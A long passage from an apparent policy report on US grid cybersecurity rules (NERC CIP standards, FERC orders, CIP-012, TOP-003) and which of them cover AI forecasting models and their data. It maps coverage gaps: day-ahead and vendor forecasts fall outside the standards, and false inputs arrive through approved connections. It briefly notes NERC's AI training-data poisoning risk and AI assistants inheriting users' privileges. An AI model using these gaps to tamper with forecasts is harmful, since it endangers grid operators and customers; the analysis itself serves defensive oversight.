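| October 2022 | A NERC review recommends stronger controls |
| December 2024 | NERC files the finished standard with FERC |
| September 2025 | FERC proposes to approve it and asks for comments |
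| March 2026 | FERC approves it |
| May 2026 | The approval takes effect, and a separate plan sets when companies must comply |

The process took about three years and five months from recommendation to approval, including 15 months for FERC's review. At the same pace, a standard for forecasting models begun in December 2026 would be approved around May 2030. This estimate is rough because it rests on one case, and an urgent directive could move faster. But AI-assisted break-ins increased within months in 2026, so mandatory rules are likely to lag behind the threat.

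The comments on CIP-003-11 also show how much the standards depend on what NERC chooses to propose. Two members of the public objected that the standard requires companies to detect malicious traffic but not to respond to it, and one asked FERC to send the standard back. FERC declined because it found that NERC had reasonably put access controls and detection first, and it noted that companies must already have incident response plans. NERC has since published a roadmap for future CIP standards and told FERC that the work would consider AI among other new risks. The roadmap does not set a fixed timeline for each recommendation.

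### What section 215 leaves out

The largest exclusion is local distribution, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes and most businesses. No federal reliability standard requires a utility to protect the forecast it uses to manage rooftop solar on a neighborhood circuit from attackers. Equipment connected to local lines is not entirely exempt, however. FERC's auditors count small plants on distribution lines when they rate the importance of a control center that also runs larger plants, and they have encountered companies operating more than 500 such small sources, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly 1,700 MW).

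Section 215 does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii. It also does not let NERC or FERC set standards for adequacy, meaning enough power plants to meet demand. States decide what is adequate in much of the country, so the ten-year demand forecasts used to plan new plants are mostly a state concern. Next-day forecasts are part of grid operations.

Even within operations, Congress focused on a narrow kind of harm. The law defines reliable operation as running the system so that a sudden disturbance, including a cybersecurity incident, does not cause instability or cascading failures. An attack that only made power more expensive would therefore fall outside the law's main purpose, although forecast tampering is more likely to raise costs than to cause a blackout.

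None of this prevents FERC and NERC from protecting forecasts. The law's definition of the bulk-power system includes the control systems needed to run it, and its definition of a cybersecurity incident covers data essential to reliable operation. In Order No. 693, FERC said the statute's definition of the bulk-power system is broader than NERC's BES definition, but accepted the narrower one for the time being. The law probably allows a standard on forecast security at the transmission level. Whether the existing CIP standards cover a forecasting model depends on their wording.

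Vendors are the other major group left out. A weather or forecasting company normally neither owns nor operates any part of the grid, so NERC does not register it. It might still be a "user" of the bulk-power system, but the law does not define that word. FERC declined to define it in 2007 because a definition might be too broad to be useful or so narrow that it excluded companies that belonged. In practice, NERC's registry determines who counts, and FERC has described NERC's criteria as starting with companies that use, own or operate elements of the BES. A firm that only supplies wind output forecasts does not fit that description well.

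A forecasting company that also controls power plants is a harder case. Ampyx Cyber reports that the 2026 auditors found affiliates and outside companies monitoring and controlling plants for several generator operators from a single control point. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, though together the plants met the test for medium impact. A company that sells forecasts and dispatches its customers' wind farms could be in this position. If NERC discovers that a company should have been on its registry, it can add the company, but FERC will not penalize the company for what it did before then.

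### Handing over the work but not the duty

Grid operators hire contractors for much of their technical work. Under Order No. 693, the registered entity must answer for a contractor's mistakes. It may give a task to another company, but "it may not delegate its responsibility for ensuring the task is completed."

FERC arrived at this rule while dealing with regional grid operators, whose decisions local control centers often carry out. It worried that some duties would belong to neither, and that others would have "two sets of hands on the wheel." It allowed two solutions. The regional operator can register alone and assign tasks to the local centers while remaining responsible for all of those tasks. Or the local centers can register alongside it, with a clear statement of which company must meet which requirement. The second option divides the responsibility, but only among registered companies,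 so an operator cannot use it to pass part of its duty to an unregistered forecasting vendor.

In Order No. 706, issued in 2008, FERC applied the same thinking to outside service providers. These providers are not subject to the standards, but their work must be consistent with them. The registered entity is responsible for writing that obligation into the contract and supervising the provider closely.

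FERC's auditors found that most companies supervised their contractors properly, but their 2025 report describes some that did not. One company handed most of its compliance program to a contractor and never checked the work. Another hired a firm to keep its firewall rules current, but the firm failed to do so, and the firewall kept allowing unneeded connections. A third relied on a vendor to test its building access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. All of these cases involved routine work that is easier to check than a machine-learning model.

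If a balancing authority hires a vendor to maintain a forecasting server that the CIP standards cover, and the vendor fails to install a required security update, NERC can fine the balancing authority but not the vendor. The balancing authority can recover its losses from the vendor only if their contract allows it.

The rule leaves existing duties with the registered entity when it outsources work, but does not create new ones. If no standard covers a forecasting model, an operator that outsources the model has no compliance duty for it.

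### Other bodies that compel, advise or share information

The Department of Energy (DOE) can give binding orders to grid companies only in an emergency. Under section 215A, which Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2015, the President must first identify a grid security emergency in writing. The Energy Secretary may then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. The orders can bind NERC, a Regional Entity, or any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. Each order expires within 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President finds that the emergency continues or the measure is still necessary.

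A cyberattack qualifies as an emergency if it disrupts essential devices, software or data and seriously harms reliability, or if there is imminent danger of this. A false forecast that left a region short of power during a winter storm might meet this test, but a forecast altered to shift power prices would not. Outside an emergency, the Secretary may only recommend reliability standards to the industry, according to the statute as reproduced by Lexaris.

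Two other federal bodies mainly advise grid companies on security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes security guidance for all critical infrastructure and separately works on incident reporting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical guidance that many companies use as a checklist. FERC's auditors cite documents from both as additional guidance, separate from the mandatory requirements. A grid operator does not break a reliability standard just by ignoring a NIST recommendation, but a contract or state order could make that recommendation binding.

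The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) only shares information. NERC operates it for the industry, and it sends threat intelligence to its members and partners, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for DOE in April 2024. It could warn grid operators that someone had broken into a weather vendor, but it could not make them stop using that vendor's data. Companies' sharing of sensitive grid information under section 215A is also voluntary. In the same comments, NERC listed forecasting demand and wind and solar output among the promising uses of AI, but it mentioned AI's risks briefly and did not discuss tampering with forecasts.

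State utility commissions can impose requirements on the utilities they regulate. Section 215 preserves each state's power over the safety, adequacy and reliability of its electric service, as long as the state does not contradict a federal standard. If NERC or an affected company complains of a conflict, FERC has 90 days to decide whether there is one. Section 215 also specifically allows New York to require greater reliability than the federal standards do, as long as this does not reduce reliability elsewhere. Many commissions have little or no authority over city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which answer to their own councils or boards.

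This leaves distribution utilities with different rules in different states. DOE funded a common set of cybersecurity baselines for distribution systems and the small power sources connected to them, to avoid what it called a "patchwork" of requirements. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents the state commissions, developed the baselines from CISA's general performance goals, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. DOE's accompanying guidance focuses on applying the highest-priority baselines to the most critical assets.

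The baselines are voluntary unless a state commission makes them mandatory by order or a legislature does so by law. NARUC's *Cybersecurity Baselines* describes them as a resource for states "who choose to adopt" them, and DOE's *2024 Cyber Baselines* also refers to voluntary adoption. It is unclear whether any state has made them mandatory, so finding a utility's actual duty means checking its own state's orders. A commission that adopted them would probably still have to decide whether a forecasting system is critical enough to prioritize.

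### Who must produce the forecast and supply its data?

Market rules create a different kind of duty, such as the requirement that ERCOT make its own forecasts. Texas regulators oversee the protocols that contain this requirement, because FERC does not regulate rates in most of the Texas market. The other regional grid operators work under tariffs, the published terms of their service, which require FERC's acceptance.

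In 2012, FERC's Order No. 764, *Integration of Variable Energy Resources*, changed the standard agreement that a large power plant signs when it connects to the transmission network. To support forecasting, wind and solar plants must now send the transmission provider weather readings from their own sites and data on forced outages (unexpected equipment failures). A wind plant's readings include at least temperature, wind speed, wind direction and air pressure. A solar plant sends temperature, air pressure and the strength of the sunlight.

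The duty to send data under Order No. 764 applies only to new plants, and only where the transmission provider needs the data for forecasting, according to a law firm summary by Bonnifield, Yaffe and colleagues (2012). The provider can ask for no more data than it needs to forecast that type of plant, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2012), another law firm. The order does not require older wind farms to send such data, though a regional operator's own rules may require something similar.

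Bonnifield and colleagues counted only two mandatory elements in the order, the data requirement and a requirement to let customers schedule transmission every 15 minutes. Neither requires the transmission provider to produce a forecast, and neither is a security rule. The order therefore ensures a supply of data but does not establish who must protect those data from tampering in transit. If an intruder changes the wind speeds a plant reports, the plant's owner has arguably still met its duty to send them.

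### Who is responsible for four common forecasts?

The answer for a wind plant depends on its size and connection. Ampyx Cyber explains that most wind, solar and battery plants count as part of the BES when they total more than 75 megavolt-amperes at a common connection of at least 100 kilovolts. Owners of some smaller plants, with at least 20 megavolt-amperes connected at 60 kilovolts or more, also have to register, but registration alone does not subject them to every standard. The plant's own forecast, which its owner may use to plan sales and maintenance, is separate from the forecast the grid operator makes from the plant's data. An error in the plant's own forecast mainly harms the owner, unless the owner passes that forecast on to the grid operator.

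Grid regulators normally have authority only over the buyer of a vendor's product. The table shows who would be responsible for each forecast's security, to the extent that a binding rule covers it.

| Forecast | Duty holder | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| A regional operator's net load forecast | The operator, as a registered balancing authority | The Regional Entity, NERC and FERC. Market rules come under FERC, or under Texas regulators for ERCOT |
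| A utility's distribution forecast | The utility | The state commission, or the council or board of a city-owned utility or cooperative |
| A wind plant's own forecast | The plant's owner or operator | The Regional Entity, NERC and FERC if the company is registered. The transmission provider can enforce the agreement to send data |
| A vendor's forecasting product | The buyer, for any compliance duty. The vendor owes what its contract requires | The buyer's regulators oversee the buyer. No grid regulator normally oversees the vendor |

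## Do the mandatory cybersecurity standards cover a forecasting model?

NERC's CIP standards cover a forecasting model if the computer that runs it could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, or if that computer shares a protected network with one that could. The standards often cover a model that forecasts the next few minutes for dispatch. They usually cover a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand only because of the machine or network it runs on, although the model's errors can be much larger.

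Under the standard CIP-002, each registered entity first identifies and rates its own BES Cyber Systems, then reviews the result at least every 15 months. Auditors may check the work later. The rating determines which other duties apply, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Beard (2025), in *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance*, quotes FERC staff's warning that a company with a wrong rating "may not apply the required controls consistent with the risk."

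### How the test works

The standards apply to devices, so a company first asks whether it has a "Cyber Asset," which NERC's glossary defines as a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. The server that runs a forecasting model is a Cyber Asset. The trained model is a file of numbers with some code around it, so it counts as part of that server and not as a separate Cyber Asset.

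The company then checks whether losing the server, having it run badly or having someone else take control of it would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect facilities, systems or equipment that the BES needs for reliable operation. If so, the server is a BES Cyber Asset. A BES Cyber System consists of one or more of these assets.

The 15 minutes start when the server fails to do its job or does it wrongly, not when an attacker breaks in. A server can therefore meet the test even if malware sat on it unnoticed for a year before disrupting it. Having a backup does not exempt a server either, so an operator with two forecasting servers cannot exclude one on the grounds that the other would take over.

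The last step is the impact rating, which depends on the control center or plant that the system serves. Giving only advice does not lower a forecasting server's rating. The main thresholds for control centers and plants in CIP-002-5.1a, the version now in force, are as follows.

| Rating | Typical systems |
|---|---|
| High | Those at the control center of a reliability coordinator (the company that oversees the grid across a wide region), or of a balancing authority with at least 3,000 MW of generation |
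| Medium | Those at the control center of a balancing authority with 1,500 to 3,000 MW, or of a company operating at least 1,500 MW of power plants |
| Low | The remaining BES Cyber Systems, including those at most wind and solar plants |

PJM, MISO and ERCOT are all reliability coordinators, so a BES Cyber System at one of their control centers rates high.

FERC has approved changes to these rules that most companies do not yet have to follow. Order No. 919, published in the Federal Register (2026), approved CIP-002-7, revised 18 glossary terms, including "BES Cyber Asset" and "BES Cyber System," and added four new ones. A companion order approved a further version, CIP-002-8, and a new definition of a control center. Order No. 919 took effect on May 26, 2026. Under NERC's implementation plan, its changes take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months later, which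 should be July 1, 2028. A company can adopt them earlier by notifying its Regional Entity.

The new definitions keep the 15-minute criterion. They are meant to accommodate virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. A company will be able to classify a virtual machine separately, which matters for forecasting because a model may share hardware with unrelated programs. Some developers package a model in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Order No. 919 treats a container as software, so a company would still have to classify the machine that runs it.

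### A five-minute forecast and a day-ahead forecast

In the earlier example, a balancing authority expects a net load of 20,000 MW and holds 1,000 MW of reserves. Suppose an intruder on its forecasting server lowers the five-minute forecast by 800 MW. At its next run, the dispatch software turns plants down to match the false forecast, and the area is soon up to 800 MW short. Fast reserves start responding within seconds, but they are only part of the 1,000 MW. Any remaining shortage draws power from neighboring areas or lowers the frequency. This can happen within 15 minutes, so the server probably meets the test.

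Losing the forecast altogether might do much less damage than receiving a believable but false one. ERCOT's solar forecast, for example, was on average only 25 MW more accurate per five-minute step than assuming steady output. A company that considered only outages might conclude that it could manage without the model and leave the server out, but the definition also covers misuse.

The CIP-002 test is about harm to systems needed for reliable operation, whether or not the company violates another standard. Dispatch software that sends plants the wrong instructions is plausibly such a system. The company might also argue that 15 minutes of imbalance breaks no rule, since a balancing authority may leave its area control error beyond the limit for up to 30 minutes, but that argument is weak because the test doesn't depend on breaking that rule.

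Now suppose that at 10 a.m. on Tuesday the intruder instead lowers the day-ahead forecast for 6 p.m. on Wednesday by 1,200 MW. The operator schedules too few plants, but the grid runs normally for the next 15 minutes and probably for the rest of the day. Unless later forecasts prevent it, the shortage comes 32 hours after the tampering. A server that produces only the day-ahead forecast therefore probably fails the test, although the error is 50% larger than in the five-minute example and would exhaust the reserves.

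The 15-minute limit, which separates real-time operations from planning, makes more sense for ordinary errors than for deliberate tampering. An operator who has a day to find an ordinary mistake can usually fix it cheaply. But an attacker who controls a weather feed can repeat the same false temperature in one update after another. Although the operator has a day in theory, they may learn of the error only when measured load starts to diverge from the forecast.

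Some forecasts are hard to classify. At PJM, a false hourly forecast would carry over into the five-minute forecast, but it would have little effect on the next 15 minutes, where the five-minute forecast depends mostly on measured load. The server for the hourly forecast would therefore be a borderline case. ERCOT's hourly unit commitment study is easier to classify if it only starts plants that need an hour or more to deliver power.

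### Applying the test to the four arrangements

Whether the standards cover a model can depend more on where it runs than on what it forecasts. A model inside the energy management system shares devices with software that operators need every minute, and that system clearly meets the 15-minute test. Since a Cyber Asset includes the software and data on it, even a day-ahead model running there gets the same protection.

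A separate server in the control center needs its own assessment. If it supplies the five-minute forecast to dispatch, it probably qualifies. If it produces only day-ahead forecasts, it probably doesn't, but the standards may still cover it because of its place on the network. Companies must put their networked high- and medium-impact systems inside an electronic security perimeter, a boundary that controls the traffic going in and out. Other devices inside that boundary are "Protected Cyber Assets" and must meet many of the same requirements, because an intruder could use them to attack the more important systems there. A company could remove the day-ahead server from coverage by moving it outside the perimeter, to the other side of a firewall.

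The CIP standards normally don't cover a day-ahead model on the corporate network. ERCOT's machine-learning forecast of large flexible loads may be an example. A five-minute model could be covered even there, because the 15-minute test applies regardless of where the device is located. A corporate server that feeds dispatch could therefore be a BES Cyber System that its owner has overlooked. The owner would also have to determine the server's rating. The high rating applies to systems used by and located at a control center, and NERC's definition of a control center includes its associated data centers. Whether a corporate data center counts as one of these may be debatable.

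When a vendor runs the model and sends only results, the standards in practice cover the operator's end of the connection. At MISO, for example, the on-site tool that checks vendors' wind forecasts is more likely to be covered than the vendors' own computers, because anyone who controlled the tool could change the number that dispatch uses. NERC is still working on standards for cloud services, and the vendor is not on NERC's registry.

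| Where the model runs | Five-minute forecast used in dispatch | Day-ahead forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the energy management system | Covered | Covered, because it shares the system |
| Separate control-center server | Probably covered | Covered if the server is inside the security perimeter |
| Corporate network | Probably covered, though the owner may overlook it | Normally not covered |
| Vendor's computers | The operator's receiving system is covered, but in practice the vendor's model is not | Not covered, except for any protected system that receives it |

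These answers assume that each server only forecasts. A day-ahead server that can also write to the energy management system is more dangerous, because an intruder could use that connection to disrupt operations immediately. The company has to consider everything someone could do with the server, including things it was not built to do.

### The argument for covering day-ahead forecasts

The guidance NERC published with CIP-002-5.1a offers some support for a broader reading. It lists functions that keep the grid reliable, to help companies find systems they should assess. One is balancing load and generation, in both real-time work and operations planning. Another is situational awareness, which includes planning for the current day and the next. A day-ahead net load forecast serves both functions. If NERC considers next-day planning part of reliability, it seems odd to leave out the model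 the plan depends on.

The 15-minute limit still applies, however. A company can use the guidance's list to find candidates, but each one must also meet the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. According to the guidance, the limit is meant to identify what matters to real-time operations. A next-day planning tool can therefore perform a reliability function and still be outside the standards.

The definition counts the 15 minutes from the failure of the computing device, not from the failure of a power plant that someone scheduled using its output. In this example, the forecasting server malfunctioned on Tuesday morning. A bolder argument would start the count at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, when the missing plants are needed and harm would follow within minutes, but that does not fit the definition.

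The narrower reading is more convincing, and a company that left a stand-alone day-ahead server out of its CIP program would have a good defense in an audit. It could still choose to protect the server to the level the CIP standards require. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* advises companies to keep track of every AI tool because some tools outside the scope of those standards still carry operational risk.

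### What a covered system gains

Nearly all the CIP standards apply to a forecasting server rated high-impact. Most of the same requirements apply to medium-impact systems, though some apply only when the system can be reached from outside networks. Five of the standards deal most directly with break-ins and tampering.

| Standard | What the company must do | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
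| CIP-004 | Approve each person's access and remove it when the need ends | Tampering by former staff or by employees with no reason to touch the model |
| CIP-005 | Control traffic at the security perimeter and require more than a password for remote logins by users | Entry with a stolen password |
| CIP-007 | Check for new security patches at least every 35 days, guard against malware and log security events | Entry through a known software flaw |
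| CIP-010 | Record a baseline of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and patches, and approve changes to it | Secretly replacing the forecasting program |
| CIP-015 | Watch for unusual traffic inside the network | Moving from one machine to another after a break-in |

Network monitoring under CIP-015, the newest of these duties, applies to all high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). FERC also wanted companies to monitor the systems that control electronic and physical access, including those outside the perimeter. FERC approved a revised version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*, and companies are phasing in the monitoring.

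These controls help against the AI-assisted break-ins described earlier, but much less against a false forecast input that arrives through an approved connection. If a weather supplier sends 91°F instead of 95°F, the file still has the right format and comes from the expected address at the expected time, so nothing about it would trigger network monitoring.

Configuration baselines have a similar weakness. A baseline records which forecasting program a company has installed, but retraining can change the numbers inside the model without changing the program. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that vendors' updates can also alter a model's behavior without changing any item in the baseline.

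Companies can also get exceptions for equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Under the current rules, a company applies for approval, explains why it cannot comply and describes what it will do instead. The standards approved in Order No. 919 replace this procedure with the phrase "per system capability," which appears in nine requirements that already allowed exceptions and six that did not. A company that can demonstrate its system cannot perform a required action may choose an equally effective alternative without applying for approval. NERC's example is a sealed "black box" device with few settings. A forecasting appliance locked by its vendor might fit that description.

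FERC accepted the new wording but worried that FERC would not know how companies used it. It ordered NERC to develop clear criteria and mandatory reporting for companies that rely on the exception, and to send FERC a yearly summary. Companies will not need advance approval, so an auditor may be the first outsider to examine whether a particular forecasting system qualified for an exception.

### Lighter duties for low-impact systems

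Most BES Cyber Systems are rated low-impact, and far fewer rules apply to them. CIP-003-11, which FERC approved in Order No. 918, adds requirements for these systems to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other login information in transit, and detect malicious communications. Companies previously had to look for malicious traffic only in vendors' remote connections. FERC expects the new standard to extend detection to all traffic into or out of a low-impact system that outside networks can reach.

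FERC estimated that the standard would cost about $34,000 for each of the 406 small companies it expects the standard to affect, including about $15,000 of paperwork over three years. That is a modest price for safer remote access at a company that buys forecasts from several vendors.

Low-impact systems still face far fewer requirements than higher-rated ones. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the CIP standards are keeping up with new risks, found that many basic controls would remain optional for low-impact systems even under CIP-003-11. It listed asset inventories, configuration management and patching among those that need attention. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, is only suggested for these systems. CIP-002 requires a list of the sites that contain low-impact systems, but not of the systems themselves,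 so a company may never record that its forecasting server is one.

Two balancing authorities can run the same five-minute model on identical servers in their control centers and still have different duties under the standards. If one has 3,500 MW of generation, its server is rated high-impact, so the company must check for patches, keep a configuration baseline and monitor its internal network. A company with 1,200 MW has none of these duties because its server is normally rated low-impact. The ratings reflect how much damage one compromised server could do, and an error at the smaller company would affect fewer customers.

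The reasoning is weaker if many small companies use the same forecasting product. An attacker who found a flaw in it could mislead several of them at once, and their combined error might matter to the wider grid. FERC approved CIP-003-11 partly because of coordinated attacks on low-impact systems. The standard should make such attacks harder, but systems are still rated mainly by site or control center, with no category for a vendor's product that many companies share.

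### What FERC's auditors found about AI tools

One of the three lessons that FERC staff published in October 2026 from that year's CIP audits concerns AI. According to Ampyx Cyber's account of the report, the auditors found that companies were increasingly embedding AI tools in networks subject to the CIP standards. Companies generally kept the tools under control, but they differed in how they handled the tools' access to BES Cyber Systems and to sensitive information about those systems. FERC staff call these tools "super intelligence", but federal documents have used that term for all AI since September 2026, so it does not mean that the tools outperform people.

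The lesson is based on three requirements in CIP-004-7. R4 covers approving access, R5 covers removing it, and R6 covers access to BES Cyber System Information, meaning information that could help someone break into a BES Cyber System. According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the finding is about general-purpose assistants rather than forecasting models. The audit report does not create a new standard.

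A forecasting model can still keep or gain access that nobody has reviewed. CIP-004 is largely about people, who receive training, get approval for access and lose it when they leave. A forecasting model usually runs under a service account, a login that belongs to a program. The account may read from the data archive and write to operations software for years, with no one's departure to prompt a review. If the model gains a new data connection, the account may also gain permissions that nobody considered when approving it.

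AI assistants add a more immediate risk. If an engineer uses one to fix forecasting code on a protected network, and it works with the engineer's permissions, it can read whatever the engineer can, possibly including network diagrams or login details. Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities find out where an AI agent can inherit or expand a user's privileges. The same check would make sense for forecasting tools, especially as vendors add assistants to products that companies have already approved.

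### AI in NERC's plans for future standards

NERC considered AI directly in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap*, released in January 2026. Its staff and the six Regional Entities listed 34 security risks. In July 2025, NERC asked the industry to rank them by likelihood and potential effect on reliability (NERC's survey announcement, *2025 Emerging Security Risks and CIP Standards Roadmap*, 2025). The industry's answers closely matched NERC's own priorities.

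One of the 34 risks was poisoned AI training data, which NERC described as a danger to "early adopters" of AI. In its hypothetical example, poisoned data cause an automated system to keep changing transformer settings, which makes voltage unstable and leads to unplanned power cuts. The example does not include load, wind or solar forecasts, although grid operators already use machine learning for them.

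NERC then reduced the list to 22 risks for a full assessment. It dropped those that seemed less likely or less harmful, those that the CIP standards already handled well, and those that the industry considered acceptable. NERC did not name the dropped risks when it explained the cut, so it is unclear from that explanation whether AI poisoning was among the 22.

NERC scored the remaining 22 on likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections. Forecast tampering would probably have scored low under this method even if NERC had considered it separately. Likelihood depended partly on past incidents, and there is no confirmed case of someone altering a grid forecast to mislead an operator. Impact covered only reliability, not financial losses, which are the most plausible result of such an attack. NERC cautioned that the scores were rough indications of high, medium or low risk, based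 largely on professional judgment where data were missing.

The broader findings apply to forecasting. Most of the operational technology that runs the grid now falls outside the high- and medium-impact categories, and NERC found that companies increasingly depend on low-impact systems and outside operators. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said the operating environment was changing faster than NERC could develop standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

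The recommendations include no controls specific to AI models, such as checking training data or testing a model before use. NERC proposed requiring multi-factor authentication for people who connect remotely to low-impact systems, and studying better protection for data sent over telephone and internet companies' networks. It also gave its project on cloud services a higher priority. These measures could help keep an intruder away from a forecasting server or its data. NERC separately listed technologies whose risks it would monitor as their use grows. The list includes large electricity users, companies that control many small power sources, and electric vehicle chargers, but not AI.

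## How do reliability standards protect the data that forecasts use?

US reliability standards most strongly protect data that grid operators use in real time and send between control centers. Forecasts also need weather predictions, power plant readings and years of stored history, which the standards protect less, and in some cases not at all.

The standards also do more to keep data unaltered than to ensure the data were accurate when first recorded. Suppose a utility measures a load of 5,000 MW, and an intruder on a phone company's network changes the figure to 4,800 MW on its way to the balancing authority. This unauthorized change is a loss of data integrity, and cryptography can expose it. The sender attaches a check value computed from the message and a secret key, and the altered message no longer matches that value.

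If the meter is badly calibrated, or the intruder controls the meter itself, it might report a false reading of 4,800 MW. The check value would still match, because the balancing authority would receive exactly the number the meter sent. To catch the error, the operator has to compare the reading with another source, such as a second meter. A forecast needs data that are both unaltered and true, because a false number affects the model in the same way whether the meter produced it or someone changed it later.

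### Data sent between control centers

CIP-012 covers data in transit. Its second version, NERC's *CIP-012-2*, became mandatory on July 1, 2026, according to *Standards Update*, a Texas Reliability Entity presentation (Coyne, 2026). It applies to balancing authorities, reliability coordinators, and the owners and operators of transmission lines and power plants, if they own or operate a control center. Each organization needs a written plan to reduce the risk of "unauthorized modification" of data used in "Real-time Assessment and Real-time monitoring" while the data travel between control centers. The plan must also address unauthorized disclosure and lost connections.

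A control center is a place where staff monitor and control the high-voltage grid in real time. Under NERC's glossary, a power plant operator's control room counts as a control center only if it runs plants at two or more locations. CIP-012 covers links between two companies' control centers and between one company's main and backup centers.

CIP-012 applies regardless of the impact ratings that determine most other cybersecurity duties. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP-012-1 In Depth* (2020), an article from one of NERC's six Regional Entities, calls this unusual among the CIP standards. A balancing authority with 1,200 MW of generation therefore has the same duty as PJM to protect its real-time data in transit. When FERC approved the first version, it estimated that 719 of about 1,482 registered US companies would have new paperwork.

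An auditor would ask for the plan and for proof that the company carried it out, such as a network diagram that marks where encryption starts and ends. If different companies own the two control centers, the auditor would also look for a contract or other record of each company's responsibilities. NERC's examples of protection methods include encryption and restricting physical access to the unencrypted parts of a network. CIP-012 gives the auditor no reason to check whether the load figures were right, so a company could pass even if a faulty meter supplied the data it protects.

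The part about lost connections is new in version 2. FERC ordered it in January 2020 in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-012-1*, known as Order No. 866. NERC had argued that other standards already dealt with the problem by requiring control centers to have redundant equipment and backup facilities. FERC disagreed because redundant equipment inside a control center does not keep the line between two centers working. Companies must now identify how they will cope with a failed link and start to restore it.

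Many of these lines belong to telecommunications companies, which FERC does not regulate. FERC responded that grid companies could write service commitments into their contracts, as they already do with other suppliers. The new duty most helps forecasts of the next few minutes, because short-term models start from the latest measured load.

### Why the day-ahead forecast falls outside CIP-012

Operators use two NERC-defined studies, one for current conditions and one for the next day, to check whether the grid would stay within safe limits if a line or plant failed. CIP-012 names only the study of current conditions.

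| | Real-time Assessment | Operational Planning Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions studied | Existing and potential conditions, from real-time data | Projected conditions for next-day operations |
| Demand input in the definition | Load | Load forecasts |
| Does CIP-012 name it? | Yes | No |

Load forecasts therefore appear only in the definition of the next-day study. The list of inputs in each definition is explicitly incomplete, so an operator could also use a forecast in a Real-time Assessment. But NERC's glossary defines "Real-time" as present time as opposed to future time, so it is hard to argue that a forecast for tomorrow evening is real-time data.

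In its petition to FERC, NERC explained that CIP-012 left out next-day planning data because operators do not use them in real time. Suppose a utility's control center sends its reliability coordinator a day-ahead forecast of 21,200 MW, and an intruder changes it to 20,000 MW in transit. CIP-012 did not require either company to guard against this.

It is less clear whether CIP-012 covers the five-minute forecast, because NERC has never defined "Real-time monitoring." In 2019 FERC worried that companies would not know which data to protect, and it proposed making NERC clarify this. One commenter, Appelbaum, supported a definition partly because real-time monitoring feeds automatic dispatch. NERC and several industry groups replied that companies already knew which data to protect, because two operating standards, TOP-003 and IRO-010, make operators list the data they need. FERC accepted this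 and dropped its proposal, on the understanding that CIP-012 covers the same real-time data as those lists.

An operator can therefore influence which data CIP-012 covers by what it puts in its own list. If a balancing authority lists a neighbor's five-minute load forecast among the data it needs for real-time monitoring, CIP-012 probably covers that forecast while it is sent between the two control centers, but probably not if the authority lists it only under its other analysis work.

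One reason for this narrow scope comes from an earlier order, No. 822, in which FERC said that data differ in how much risk they pose and may not all need the same protection. Like the 15-minute limit in CIP-002, that reasoning makes more sense for ordinary errors than for deliberate tampering. NERC had a better reason to leave out phone calls, since an operator who suspects a problem can hang up and call back on a trusted line.

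NERC's reason for leaving out stored data is weaker. It said these data sit inside BES Cyber Systems, which other CIP standards already protect. This may be true of the real-time readings in a control center, but often not of the archive used to train a forecasting model, which may be on a corporate network or a vendor's computers.

Companies sometimes protect day-ahead forecasts even though CIP-012 doesn't require it. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, pointed out that data sharing the same equipment will generally receive the same protection. FERC agreed that a company could comply by protecting everything on a link to the highest level, without sorting the data by type. A day-ahead forecast on that link would then be as safe as the real-time data. But the company could still move the forecast to an ordinary internet connection without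 violating the standard.

### Who can demand data, and on what terms?

TOP-003 lets balancing authorities and transmission operators demand data from other registered entities. Version 7, which FERC addressed in a February 2025 letter order, became mandatory on October 1, 2026. IRO-010, whose version 5 is now in force, gives reliability coordinators a similar power.

Under NERC's *TOP-003-7*, a balancing authority must write a specification of the data it needs for "its analysis functions, Real-time monitoring, and Near-Term Energy Reliability Assessments." The term "analysis functions" is broad enough to include the inputs to a day-ahead forecast. The balancing authority can also use the specification to request data from outside the Bulk Electric System, such as the output of small solar plants. A transmission operator writes a similar specification for its real-time and next-day studies.

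The specification must say when each company has to send its data. It must also contain:

- criteria for the availability and accuracy of the data, "as applicable"
- a way to update or correct the data
- a format that both sides accept
- "mutually agreeable" methods for transferring the data securely

TOP-003 covers the accuracy of data as well as its integrity, and it applies more widely than CIP-012. A balancing authority could require a wind farm to report wind speed to within one meter per second and to send corrections within an hour. It could also require encryption all the way from the plant if the owner agrees.

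However, the standard sets no minimum for data accuracy or security. The operator chooses the accuracy criteria, and the words "as applicable" allow it to set none for some data. The two companies also choose the security method. A strict operator and a lax one could therefore both comply while giving their forecasts very different protection.

An auditor would first ask the balancing authority for its current, dated specification and for evidence, such as email records, that it went to the right companies. The auditor would then ask those companies to show that they followed it. Either copies of data transmissions or a statement from the company that received the data would be enough. An incomplete specification is a violation, but an auditor could easily miss a believable false reading that met every deadline and format rule.

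Companies that supply data normally have to keep this evidence for only 90 days, although an auditor can ask for other proof covering the time since the last audit. Some input errors in ERCOT's dispatch software went unnoticed for longer. By the time someone discovered such an error, the records of what the supplier originally sent might be gone.

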